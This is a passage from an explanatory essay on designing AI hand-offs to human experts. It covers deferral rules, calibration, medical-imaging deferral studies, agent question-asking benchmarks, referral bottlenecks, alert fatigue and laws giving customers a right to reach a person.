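*Using an AI tool to prioritize specialty referrals for primary care patients* describes a registered trial in Brazil that uses a cut-off of this kind. The trial will test AI screening of referrals from family clinics to specialists in the state of Rio Grande do Sul. It will measure which referrals get authorised, how long patients wait and whether their specialist visits were appropriate. It excludes referrals on which the AI is less than 80% confident, as well as those with attachments or earlier rounds of discussion, so the results can't show whether human screeners do better than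 the AI on those referrals.

A single cut-off also treats every error alike, though wrongly refusing a referral is usually worse than wrongly approving one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule, which is to defer when even the best answer has a higher expected loss than deferring. Suppose a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 10, a wrong approval as 1 and the use of a human screener's time as 0.5. The AI should then refuse a referral only if the patient has less than a 5% chance of needing a specialist, approve it if the chance is above 50%, and leave everything in between to a person. With an 80% cut-off for both decisions, it would refuse some patients who had nearly a 20% chance of needing a specialist.

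### Experts make mistakes too

Chow's rule gives every deferral the same cost, as if the expert were always right. If the expert can be wrong too, the AI should defer when

AI's chance of error > expert's chance of error + c.

This is the idea behind learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Predict Responsibly*. They prove that the new rule is equivalent to the old one if the expert is equally reliable on every case. For example, if the expert has a 5% chance of being wrong on any case, and using the expert's time adds a penalty of 0.05, the AI defers whenever its own chance of being wrong is above 10%.

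The rules lead to different decisions when the expert is better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues imagine an AI that looks for melanoma and is bad at recognising the kind without dark pigment. Under Chow's rule, the AI would refer any patient who might have this kind to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the AI should make the diagnosis itself, even when it is uncertain.

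The difference matters most when experts are short of time. Suppose an expert has room for only one of these two cases.

| | AI is right | Expert is right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Case 2 | 80% | 98% | 18 points |

If the AI defers the case it is least sure about, it sends case 1 and gains 2 percentage points, whereas deferring case 2, where the expert adds most, would gain 18. The escalation rate is 50% either way. If c were 0.05, case 1 wouldn't be worth sending even if the expert had time for both, because the gain is only 0.02.

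The choice of cases can also make a service less fair. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested an AI that flagged hateful or offensive tweets and could defer to a simulated human moderator. The AI alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. The moderator's gap was 3 points. But when the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right, the gap rose to 44.9 points.

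### Training a system to defer

To learn where an expert is better, a system needs past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The simplest method trains one model to predict the correct answer and another to predict whether the expert will be right. The system then leaves a case to the expert when the expert is more likely to be right than the first model.

Mozannar and Sontag instead train one model that has "defer" as an extra answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty:

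−log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of "defer"),

where the second part counts only if the expert was right. With enough data, the model's scores for its best answer and for "defer" end up in the same ratio as the AI's and the expert's chances of being right. In case 2, that ratio is 80 to 98, so the model defers.

A single model can also concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly, which helps when data are limited. In a test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, the single model and the expert together were right about 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the two-model method.

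Expert answers are usually the hardest data to collect. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had both people's answers and the correct answers for 5,000 images, but only the correct answers for another 50,000. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when people make mistakes, and used its predictions to fill in the missing answers. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time and left about half of the images to people. The two-model method was right 95.1% of the time and left only a fifth to people. People alone would have scored about 95.2%, so the first system gained about one percentage point of accuracy while the second mainly saved work, and which is better depends on the cost of people's time.

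Most services don't have suitable records because they usually have expert decisions only for the cases that someone escalated, which may differ from the cases that frontline users kept. *L2D-Clinical* (2026), which applies the method to medical text, points out that a new task has no cases yet that both decision-makers have judged. It also warns that the patterns a system learns may become outdated as language models improve.

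Missing data are less of a problem if the system can learn from several experts. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, since people tend to make similar mistakes. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a method that allows for missing expert answers and controls how much work each expert receives. Without this control, a system could keep choosing the best expert until that person had too many cases.

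### Deferral in medical imaging

The best-known medical system for deciding when to defer to a clinician is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and its partners published in 2023. It works with an existing diagnostic AI and doesn't need access to the images. It learns from past cases, using the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each level of the AI's confidence (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It then accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high, and typically defers to a clinician when the score is in between.

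In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested CoDoC on past breast scans from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. Two people normally read each scan in English screening, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers caught | False alarms among women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, no AI | 67.6% | 3.9% |
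| AI alone | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 3.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 3.5% |

The version that deferred to two readers cut the readers' work by about two-thirds. These figures imply about a fifth fewer false alarms than two readers without AI, though the researchers' main reported figure is 25%.

The one-reader version needed far fewer human readings, only about 15 per 100 women. But it caught 3.2 percentage points fewer cancers than two readers without AI, or about 13 fewer among the 414 women. The study counted one result as no worse than another if the difference was at most five percentage points. A screening service might not accept that many missed cancers, even to save a lot of staff time.

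CoDoC reduced false alarms for tuberculosis by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no way of using the confidence score to choose cases would have significantly improved results. A confidence score is useful for deferral only if it helps identify cases where the clinician would do better.

CoDoC may also need more data than the few hundred examples that Dvijotham and Cemgil say are typically enough. The English version was trained on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and the researchers used nearly 49,000 more to choose its settings. CoDoC had not been used in a real clinic, and the clinicians' opinions came from their ordinary work. Readers who receive only the cases an AI defers will see cancer more often, and may judge scans differently as a result.

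Later studies have mostly looked for ways to reduce experts' workload further or to divide the work better. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist by 73.7–92.0%. There was a clear reason to divide the cases, because radiologists were better at diagnosing advanced scarring and the AI was better at diagnosing early scarring.

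*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI advice. A system that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone. When the system could also defer to a radiologist who had the AI's advice, it deferred 38% of cases and was 97.5% accurate.

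The 97.5% should be treated with some caution. No fixed group of radiologists had read all the images, so Sun and colleagues merged their answers into those of one imaginary radiologist. The system also did equally well when given only the condition in question, without any information about the patient's image. Much of the gain may therefore come from a simple rule for each condition, which a hospital could write down without training a model.

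### What people do with the uncertain cases

Records of how experts worked before they had an AI can be a poor guide to how they will work with one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studied this in an online experiment in which ordinary American adults judged whether statements were true or false. Participants could look things up and earned more for correct answers. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and its estimates were calibrated.

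In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI's estimate. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

The lower effort reduced accuracy only modestly. The researchers attribute most of the lost accuracy to people's overconfidence in their own information. For example, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weigh the AI's estimate properly would have added only 0.1.

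Based on these results, Agarwal and colleagues designed several ways to divide the work and tested them on new participants.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The best approach was to let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for those statements made no significant difference, because an estimate near 50% gives them little information.

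In the same experiment, people working without AI were right about 61% of the time on statements that the AI rated as probably false. When they were told the AI's rating, they were right 73% of the time. A system trained on old records of people working without AI would therefore underestimate how well they do on these statements with the AI's help.

People can add less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best policy would have given people 45.5% of statements with GPT-4o, but only 13.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that could also search the web. The gain in accuracy over letting the AI decide everything would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. People would have to check about 20 statements for each extra correct answer with GPT-4o, and about 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers didn't account for the time people spend checking, so Chow's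 rule would give people even fewer statements.

These estimates assume that people respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. More importantly, the participants weren't experts. A specialist or supervisor may know things the AI can't look up, which would make more cases worth deferring.

### How sure is a language model?

All these rules need an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong. With a language model, one way to get this estimate is to look at the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a statement after the words "True or False" and compared its probabilities for "true" and "false". Another way is to ask the model to write down how likely a statement is to be true. A third is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

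For GPT-4o, the next-word probabilities were much more useful. They classified 73.3% of statements correctly, compared with 67.5% for the written estimates and about 66% for calling every statement true. But developers can't easily get such probabilities from newer models that reason before answering, so the researchers had to use written estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these seemed rounded. If a model writes "90%" whenever its chance of being right is between 85% and 95%, a service with a 90% cut-off can't separate the cases it should defer from the rest.

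Developers can correct a model's overconfident scores if they have enough past cases with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. If only 80% of the statements with a score of 95% are true, their new score is 80%. The correction still can't separate true statements from false ones that had the same score.

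*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies language models that must either carry out a decision or pass it to a person. It finds that overconfident models act when they should escalate, and underconfident models escalate decisions they could handle.

Suppose an error costs 10 units, a person's review costs 1, and the person is always right. The AI should defer when its chance of error is above 10%. If it would be wrong on 20% of a group of cases but estimates 5%, it keeps them all, and the average cost per case is 2 units instead of 1. If it would be wrong on 5% but estimates 20%, it defers them all, and the average cost is 1 unit instead of 0.5.

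*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and deferrals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate confidence cut-off for each type of answer. For example, if a shop's AI is overconfident when it classifies refund claims as honest, the shop could require higher confidence for that answer than for others.

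Better confidence estimates may help more than a more sophisticated way of choosing who gets each case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves that the extra loss from poor deferral decisions has a limit, which depends on how well calibrated the system is. The paper studies an AI that defers to a stronger AI, but the same comparison of losses applies when a person takes over. Confident mistakes do the most harm because the system has no signal to defer.

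A service can more easily leave questions to a person when its model declines those it can't answer instead of guessing. Suppose two models each fail to answer 400 factual questions correctly. One guesses on 5% of them, giving 20 wrong answers, and the other guesses on 60%, giving 240. They decline the rest, so the service could send a person 380 questions from the first model but only 160 from the second.

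A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model good at deferral. A model that declined every question would never guess, but it would send people all the questions it could have answered. Factual questions are also easier to score than decisions about patients or refunds, so a service would need to test models on its own cases.

### Noticing that something is missing

An AI can also be sure of its reasoning but lack a fact that only a person can supply. This is a common problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and may have to guess what the user wants. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents notice what they are missing and ask for it.

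Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that leading coding agents completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice for themselves that something was missing or unclear. In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues gave agents three attempts at each task and reported success rates of 80–90% with full information and about 30% at best without it. These agents could have got the missing information by using a tool to ask a person.

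*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) adds several obstacles, such as missing or contradictory information, to each of a set of existing software and database tasks. An agent must resolve every obstacle in a task to pass. If a task has four obstacles and an agent has an independent 90% chance of asking about each one, it would ask about all four only about 66% of the time. The low scores therefore don't mean that agents miss nearly every obstacle.

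The benchmark scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines recall (the share of obstacles the agent asks about) with precision (the share of its questions that are useful). If an agent facing four obstacles asks five questions, and three of them each resolve a different obstacle, its recall is 75%, its precision is 60% and its Ask-F1 is about 67%. An agent that asks fifty questions might cover every obstacle, but its low precision would lower its score. When the researchers rewarded a mid-sized model for a higher Ask-F1 during training, it became better at judging when to ask.

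Another trained agent does fairly well on simpler tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its agent asked a question about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly chose whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague or clear. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they chose correctly, so an agent's asking rate, like a clinic's referral rate, is a poor guide to whether it asks in the right cases.

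High test scores can also hide a lot of over-escalation. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI that questions customers of a regulated service and sends them to the right team. Its hand-offs to people had precision and recall above 90%, but precision depends on how many customers in the test needed a person. If half did, 90% precision and recall would mean that the AI unnecessarily sent 10% of the others to a person. In a live service where only 5% of customers need a person, the same AI would send 140 of every 1,000 customers to staff, and only 45 of those 140 would need it.

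Benchmarks also need a definition of asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only an explicit request to the user or another person in charge of the task. It does not count cases where an agent mentions its doubts and then carries on, or simply stops. It estimates how much a question would help by assuming that, after asking, the agent does as well as it does with full instructions. This is a best case, because a busy supervisor may answer only part of the question or not reply at all.

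## What makes a hand-off work once it has been advised?

Even when a frontline user gets good advice to escalate a case, the patient may never see an expert, because the user may ignore the advice, the patient may not go, or the expert may have no time. Patients who do go may arrive without the information the expert needs. A tool that finds many more sick people therefore doesn't always get many more of them treated.

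### A hospital with 60 places

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a group of clinics, and 50 of them are seriously ill. Without AI, health workers refer 40 patients, 20 of whom are seriously ill. With an AI tool, they refer 200, including 45 of the seriously ill. In both cases, 60% of the referred patients go to the hospital, which has room for 60 patients.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
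| Referred | 40 | 200 |
| Seriously ill among them | 20 | 45 |
| Arrive at the hospital | 24 | 120 |
| Seriously ill among them | 12 | 27 |
| Seen by a doctor | 24 | 60 |
| Seriously ill among them | 12 | 13.5 |

The last figure assumes that the hospital takes patients in random order. With the tool, health workers refer more than twice as many seriously ill patients, but doctors see only one or two more of them.

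Free transport wouldn't help here. If 90% of the referred patients went instead of 60%, 180 would arrive, about 40 of them seriously ill, and on average 13.5 of the 60 places would still go to the seriously ill. Once the hospital is full, the number of seriously ill patients who get a place depends only on their share of the arrivals. The same money could save lives in a district where the hospital is half empty.

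Sorting the queue helps, even when the sorting is far from perfect. Suppose a nurse marks 40 of the 120 arrivals as urgent, and 22 of the 27 seriously ill patients are among them. If the hospital sees those 40 first and then 20 of the others, it will see about 23 seriously ill patients, nearly twice as many as without the tool.

### When the user ignores the advice

The example starts with the referrals that health workers made, but some advice to refer never leads to a referral. One common explanation is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because so many of them don't matter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

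The review also describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, the clinically significant share rose from about one in twelve to one in three.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The number of alerts may not be the cause, since nurses on busy wards probably get more alerts and also have less time for each one.

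A high override rate doesn't prove that people are ignoring good advice. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may know of an exception. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. For 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Those responses are sensible if the clinicians followed through.

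Another set of alerts warned about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts, but the rate was 52% in family and internal medicine and 4% in emergency care. Clinicians also overrode 60% of alerts about patients who had already taken such a drug, but only about 4% of the rest. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again.

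An AI that recommends referral could cause the same problem if it has no record of what has already happened. A doctor who is advised to send a patient to a cardiologist, when the patient saw one last week, will learn to dismiss such advice. But users also dismiss good advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five of the AI's red alerts, although an expert panel approved of more than nine in ten of them.

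### When the patient does not go

Attendance can vary a lot even within one programme. *Progress of the Egyptian National Newborn Hearing Screening (ENHS) Program* reports that 20.7% of the 16,041 infants referred for diagnosis in 2020–2021 attended the appointment. In each of the next two years, about 69% of those referred did.

Services often don't know why people miss follow-up. *Epidemiological characteristics and risk factors of high-risk HPV infection* reports that 82% of 3,358 Chinese women with abnormal cervical screening results had the follow-up examination. Of the 606 with no recorded examination, 115 refused and 24 had gone elsewhere, but the programme lost touch with the other 467.

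Software can't do much about the obstacles that TIMCI found, such as transport, cost and doubts about hospital care, but it may be able to give people their results sooner. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a trial in which some patients in the standard-care group may wait three or four weeks for their result. The trial counts how many people attend an eye clinic within eight weeks of screening, which is a much better measure of a hand-off than the number of referrals. More trials of AI could use it.

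Some hand-offs fail because of poor records. A Sri Lankan programme screened 22,697 people for risk factors for conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, and staff did not record where to send 45.3% of them. *Outcomes and Challenges in Noncommunicable Disease Care Provision in Health Facilities* also reports that staff sent 2,607 of the 8,211 people who needed a medical clinic to a healthy lifestyle centre instead. An AI that filled in the destination could prevent many of these mistakes, but it might do little for attendance, since only 1,199 people (8.3% of those eligible) made a follow-up visit to a lifestyle centre.

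### What the expert receives

A specialist with a few minutes per patient can lose much of that time to basic questions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether a chatbot called PreA could ask those questions beforehand. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists from 24 fields at two busy hospitals in western China.

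The researchers randomly assigned patients to use the PreA chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist as usual. Patients who used PreA spent about three and a half minutes answering its questions by voice or text on a phone. The chatbot then wrote a referral report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the report before the patient came in.

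| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialists' rating of the report for coordinating care, out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Help from staff made no significant difference to any of these results. The shorter consultations are impressive because reading the report took only about 12 seconds longer than reading the usual one. The gap in specialists' ratings is less impressive than it looks, because the report for patients without PreA gave only their age and sex. The ratings therefore show only that specialists prefer a detailed report to one with almost no information. A chatbot's report might have no advantage over a good letter from a family doctor.

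Shorter consultations can also be a bad sign if specialists simply accept the AI's conclusions. Tao and colleagues checked for this by comparing specialists' notes across the groups, and found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is somewhat reassuring, but many notes were incomplete, and the trial's main outcomes did not include patients' health.

Participating specialists saw 15.3% more patients per shift than similar colleagues who weren't in the trial. This comparison wasn't randomised, and specialists who volunteer for a trial may work faster anyway. If the effect is real, the hospital with 60 places could see about 69 patients. If it saw them in random order, 15 or 16 of them would be seriously ill, instead of 13.5, so faster consultations would help much less than sorting the queue.

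Copying existing practice can make an AI's reports worse. Before the trial, the researchers further trained another version of PreA on recordings of 515 local primary care consultations. In 300 simulated cases, this version omitted a needed diagnosis 30% of the time and needed tests 39% of the time. It reproduced the shortcuts and unfriendly tone of hurried doctors. A company that trains an AI on its old hand-off notes could have the same problem.

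Sometimes the expert doesn't need to see the patient. *Improving the Referral Process, Timeliness, Effectiveness, and Equity of Access* describes a service in Quebec through which primary care providers sent specialists 1,016 written requests over 19 months. Specialists replied in four days on average, which is quick enough for a rash but too slow for a child with dangerously low oxygen. An AI could draft the requests, but specialists will probably get more of them if asking becomes easier.

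### Telling people that the AI has deferred

An AI that handles some cases itself has to tell people when it defers a case to them. The rules for choosing which cases to defer usually assume that people judge a deferred case as they would without the AI. Two experiments suggest that this assumption is wrong and that the wording of the hand-off matters.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that an AI was too uncertain to classify. Depending on the photograph, they learned only that the AI had deferred, only what it had guessed, both, or neither.

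People were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, compared with 58.4% when told nothing. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph. Showing the AI's guess made people less accurate overall. Compared with telling them nothing, showing only the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

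At those rates, a guess helps on average only if it is right more than 63% of the time. The AI was right on about half of the photographs in the experiment, because the researchers had selected them that way, and on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. So hiding its guesses would probably be better in real use too. In the earlier experiment with true and false statements, showing the AI's estimates on uncertain cases didn't cause this harm, perhaps because a probability near 50% sounds less like an answer than a guess of "no animal" does.

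Deferral worked less well in a medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. An AI gave a score for each condition. For one group of clinicians, the researchers hid the scores that were wrong, along with a few that were right, and showed the message "the model defers to you".

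| On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong | No AI | AI's score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the bad scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. When the AI showed no score for a condition, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that a missing score didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily.

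The AI deferred on the whole photograph in the first experiment but on only part of the patient's case in the second. Partial deferral may be riskier because people can mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. For example, a support AI might solve two of a customer's three problems and leave the third to an agent, who sees a mostly finished case and closes it. A message that names what was left out, such as "I have not checked for heart failure, please check", might work better than a general statement that the AI defers, but neither experiment tested this.

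Practice with decision support might also help. When the AI deferred, clinicians who had used decision support before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than they did with no AI, compared with 13 points more for the others. But the experienced group was older and included more doctors, and Jabbour and colleagues had too few participants to test the difference. The overall results may also be too favourable to deferral, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, whereas a real system would show some wrong scores.

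### Who pays for a hand-off?

A business pays for its staff's time, but the customer bears most of the harm from a wrong answer. Suppose a hand-off costs a shop £5, and a wrong answer from its chatbot does £50 of harm, of which the shop bears only £10 in lost business. The chatbot should hand over any case where it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong if all the harm counts, but the cut-off rises to 50% if only the shop's own losses count. If a regulator fined the shop £5,000 for every wrong answer, the cut-off would drop to about 0.1%, and staff would get almost every case.

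A shop can also mistake failures for successes if it counts every chat that ends without a human as resolved, because some of those customers simply gave up. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) raises this problem in discussing customer service rules that New York City has proposed.

Software companies' prices also affect hand-offs. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes hand-offs a little cheaper for shops, but it also gives Zendesk a reason to design an AI that hands over less often.

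### The right to reach a person

California's Assembly Bill 1609, which became law on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives customers of large companies a right to human help. When a customer asks for a person, businesses with more than $500 million in revenue must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a callback. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says the callback must come within one business day. PYMNTS reports a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reports $10,000.

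An earlier version of the bill required a connection within five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called its time limits too rigid. A company that gets ten times as many calls as usual after a storm can't hire enough staff for an afternoon. The option to call back later deals with much of this objection.

The bigger weakness is that the right depends on the customer asking for a person. It should help customers stuck in what a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis calls "chatbot purgatory", but it doesn't help a customer who believes a wrong answer and leaves satisfied. Reaching a person also achieves little if that person isn't allowed to approve a refund.

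In the European Union, the right is limited to financial services. A European Parliament summary says that consumers can request human intervention when a company uses chatbots or automated advice to sell these services at a distance. Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms* (2026) reports that the new rules replaced the old directive on 19 June 2026. Ireland has put them into national law, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026). LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reported that no such right existed across all industries and that it was unclear whether the European Commission would propose one.

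### Duties to refer people in crisis

Some American laws require the AI to start the hand-off. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes laws in 12 states on chatbots that hold ongoing, human-like conversations. All 12 require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and to refer those users to crisis services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026. The article says the other nine take effect from 2027, but Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* says that Connecticut's took effect on 1 October 2026.

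In most of these states, a company could probably comply by showing a crisis line number, whether or not the user calls it. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a way to escalate when the signs of crisis are severe or keep recurring. Oregon's law covers cases where the first referral fails. It requires the company to use clinical expertise to decide what the AI does if someone still expresses suicidal thoughts after getting the number.

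Except for Hawaii's, all of these laws exempt chatbots with a business purpose or another narrow function, so they may not protect a suicidal person who is messaging a shop's chatbot about a refund.

Penalties give companies a strong reason to refer too many people rather than too few. New York can fine a company up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Spencer Fane's *Hey Human, Don't Forget I'm Not a Human* notes that individuals can sue under the laws of California, Oregon and Washington. Showing a phone number costs a company almost nothing and is little trouble for most users, so a low threshold makes sense. But people who see the same message every time they mention a bad day may stop reading it.

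Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, and Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont have similar restrictions, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026). Whether such a ban increases escalation depends on what people do instead. Some will see a therapist, but others can't afford one and may talk to nobody.

### Designing the hand-off

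One option is to ask for the user's view before showing the AI's. Bondi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that making people think for themselves can reduce overreliance. However, the veterinary radiologists who committed to a view first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when the AI disagreed. A service could avoid this by automatically sending serious disagreements, such as those over a suspected heart attack, to an expert. Sending every disagreement would overwhelm the experts.

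The AI should also give a reason for the hand-off and a level of urgency. The reason lets the user see whether the AI has overlooked something, such as last week's visit to a cardiologist, and the level of urgency helps the hospital sort its queue. Little direct evidence supports either practice. Tiered alerts, which treat serious warnings differently from minor ones, have been shown to be feasible, but only in single-site studies. PreA's reports included reasons for and against each diagnosis, but the trial tested the whole report, so we can't tell how much the reasons contributed. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 valued its suggested diagnoses.

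The escalation threshold should depend on how many cases the experts can handle. For the Serengeti photographs, Bondi and colleagues looked for the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy without deferring more than a set share of photographs. They settled on 1%, which would take people about three hours a month, compared with up to 302 hours to check everything. Deferring more would have made the system more accurate but taken more of people's time.

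The hospital with 60 places could do something similar. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the tool's referrals from 200 to 100, and 38 of those patients are seriously ill. Sixty arrive, the hospital sees them all, and about 23 are seriously ill. That is the same result as sorting the queue, but with 100 fewer people sent to hospital. However, 12 seriously ill patients, rather than five, stay with the health worker, and they may go home thinking that they are fine. Sorting is probably safer if patients can wait near the hospital, and a higher threshold is kinder to patients if the journey takes a day. Either way, the threshold needs to change when the hospital gains a doctor or fills up during an epidemic.

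### Finding the missed cases

A service can't tell whether its threshold is too high from the cases it escalated alone. *Multi-site observational evaluation of Breast AI™-supported ultrasound risk stratification* reports that 405 of the 417 women referred for further tests had cancer, or 97.1%. That figure would be the same whether none or 50 of the other 712 women had cancer. Such a high share may even be a sign that the threshold is too high, because a service that refers only the most obvious cases will rarely be wrong.

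Waiting for patients to come back is an easy way to find some of the missed cases. *Transforming care with community breast pain clinics* describes English clinics that discharged 87.9% of their patients without further referral. Family doctors later referred 41 of 7,205 patients (0.6%) to a cancer clinic within three months. The low rate is encouraging, but it leaves out anyone whose cancer took longer than that to cause new symptoms or who didn't go back to the doctor.

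A service that can't follow up everyone needs to check a random sample of the cases it kept. In the hospital example, health workers without the tool keep 960 patients, 30 of whom are seriously ill. A doctor who examined 100 of the 960 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one seriously ill patient. With the tool and the original threshold, health workers keep 800 patients, five of whom are seriously ill. A sample of 100 would miss all five about half the time. A small audit can therefore reveal a serious problem, but finding nothing doesn't show that a tool is safe.

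Checking more of the borderline cases makes an audit more efficient. Suppose 200 of the 800 patients were just below the threshold, and these included four of the five who were seriously ill. A random 100 of those 200 would include two seriously ill patients on average, compared with 0.6 in a random 100 of all 800. Each one found would count as two in the estimate, because the doctor checked half of the group. The service would still need to sample some of the other 600, because any seriously ill patient among them is one the AI was confidently wrong about.

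Audits take time from experts who already have too little of it. A hospital with 60 places can't take 100 people who probably aren't ill. Staff could instead phone patients a few days later, as the Kenyan researchers did, and send only those who are getting worse to a doctor. A shop could ask a sample of customers whether the chatbot solved their problem, and have a supervisor read the chats of those who say it didn't. The supervisor should also read some chats from customers who say it did, because customers don't always know that an answer was wrong.
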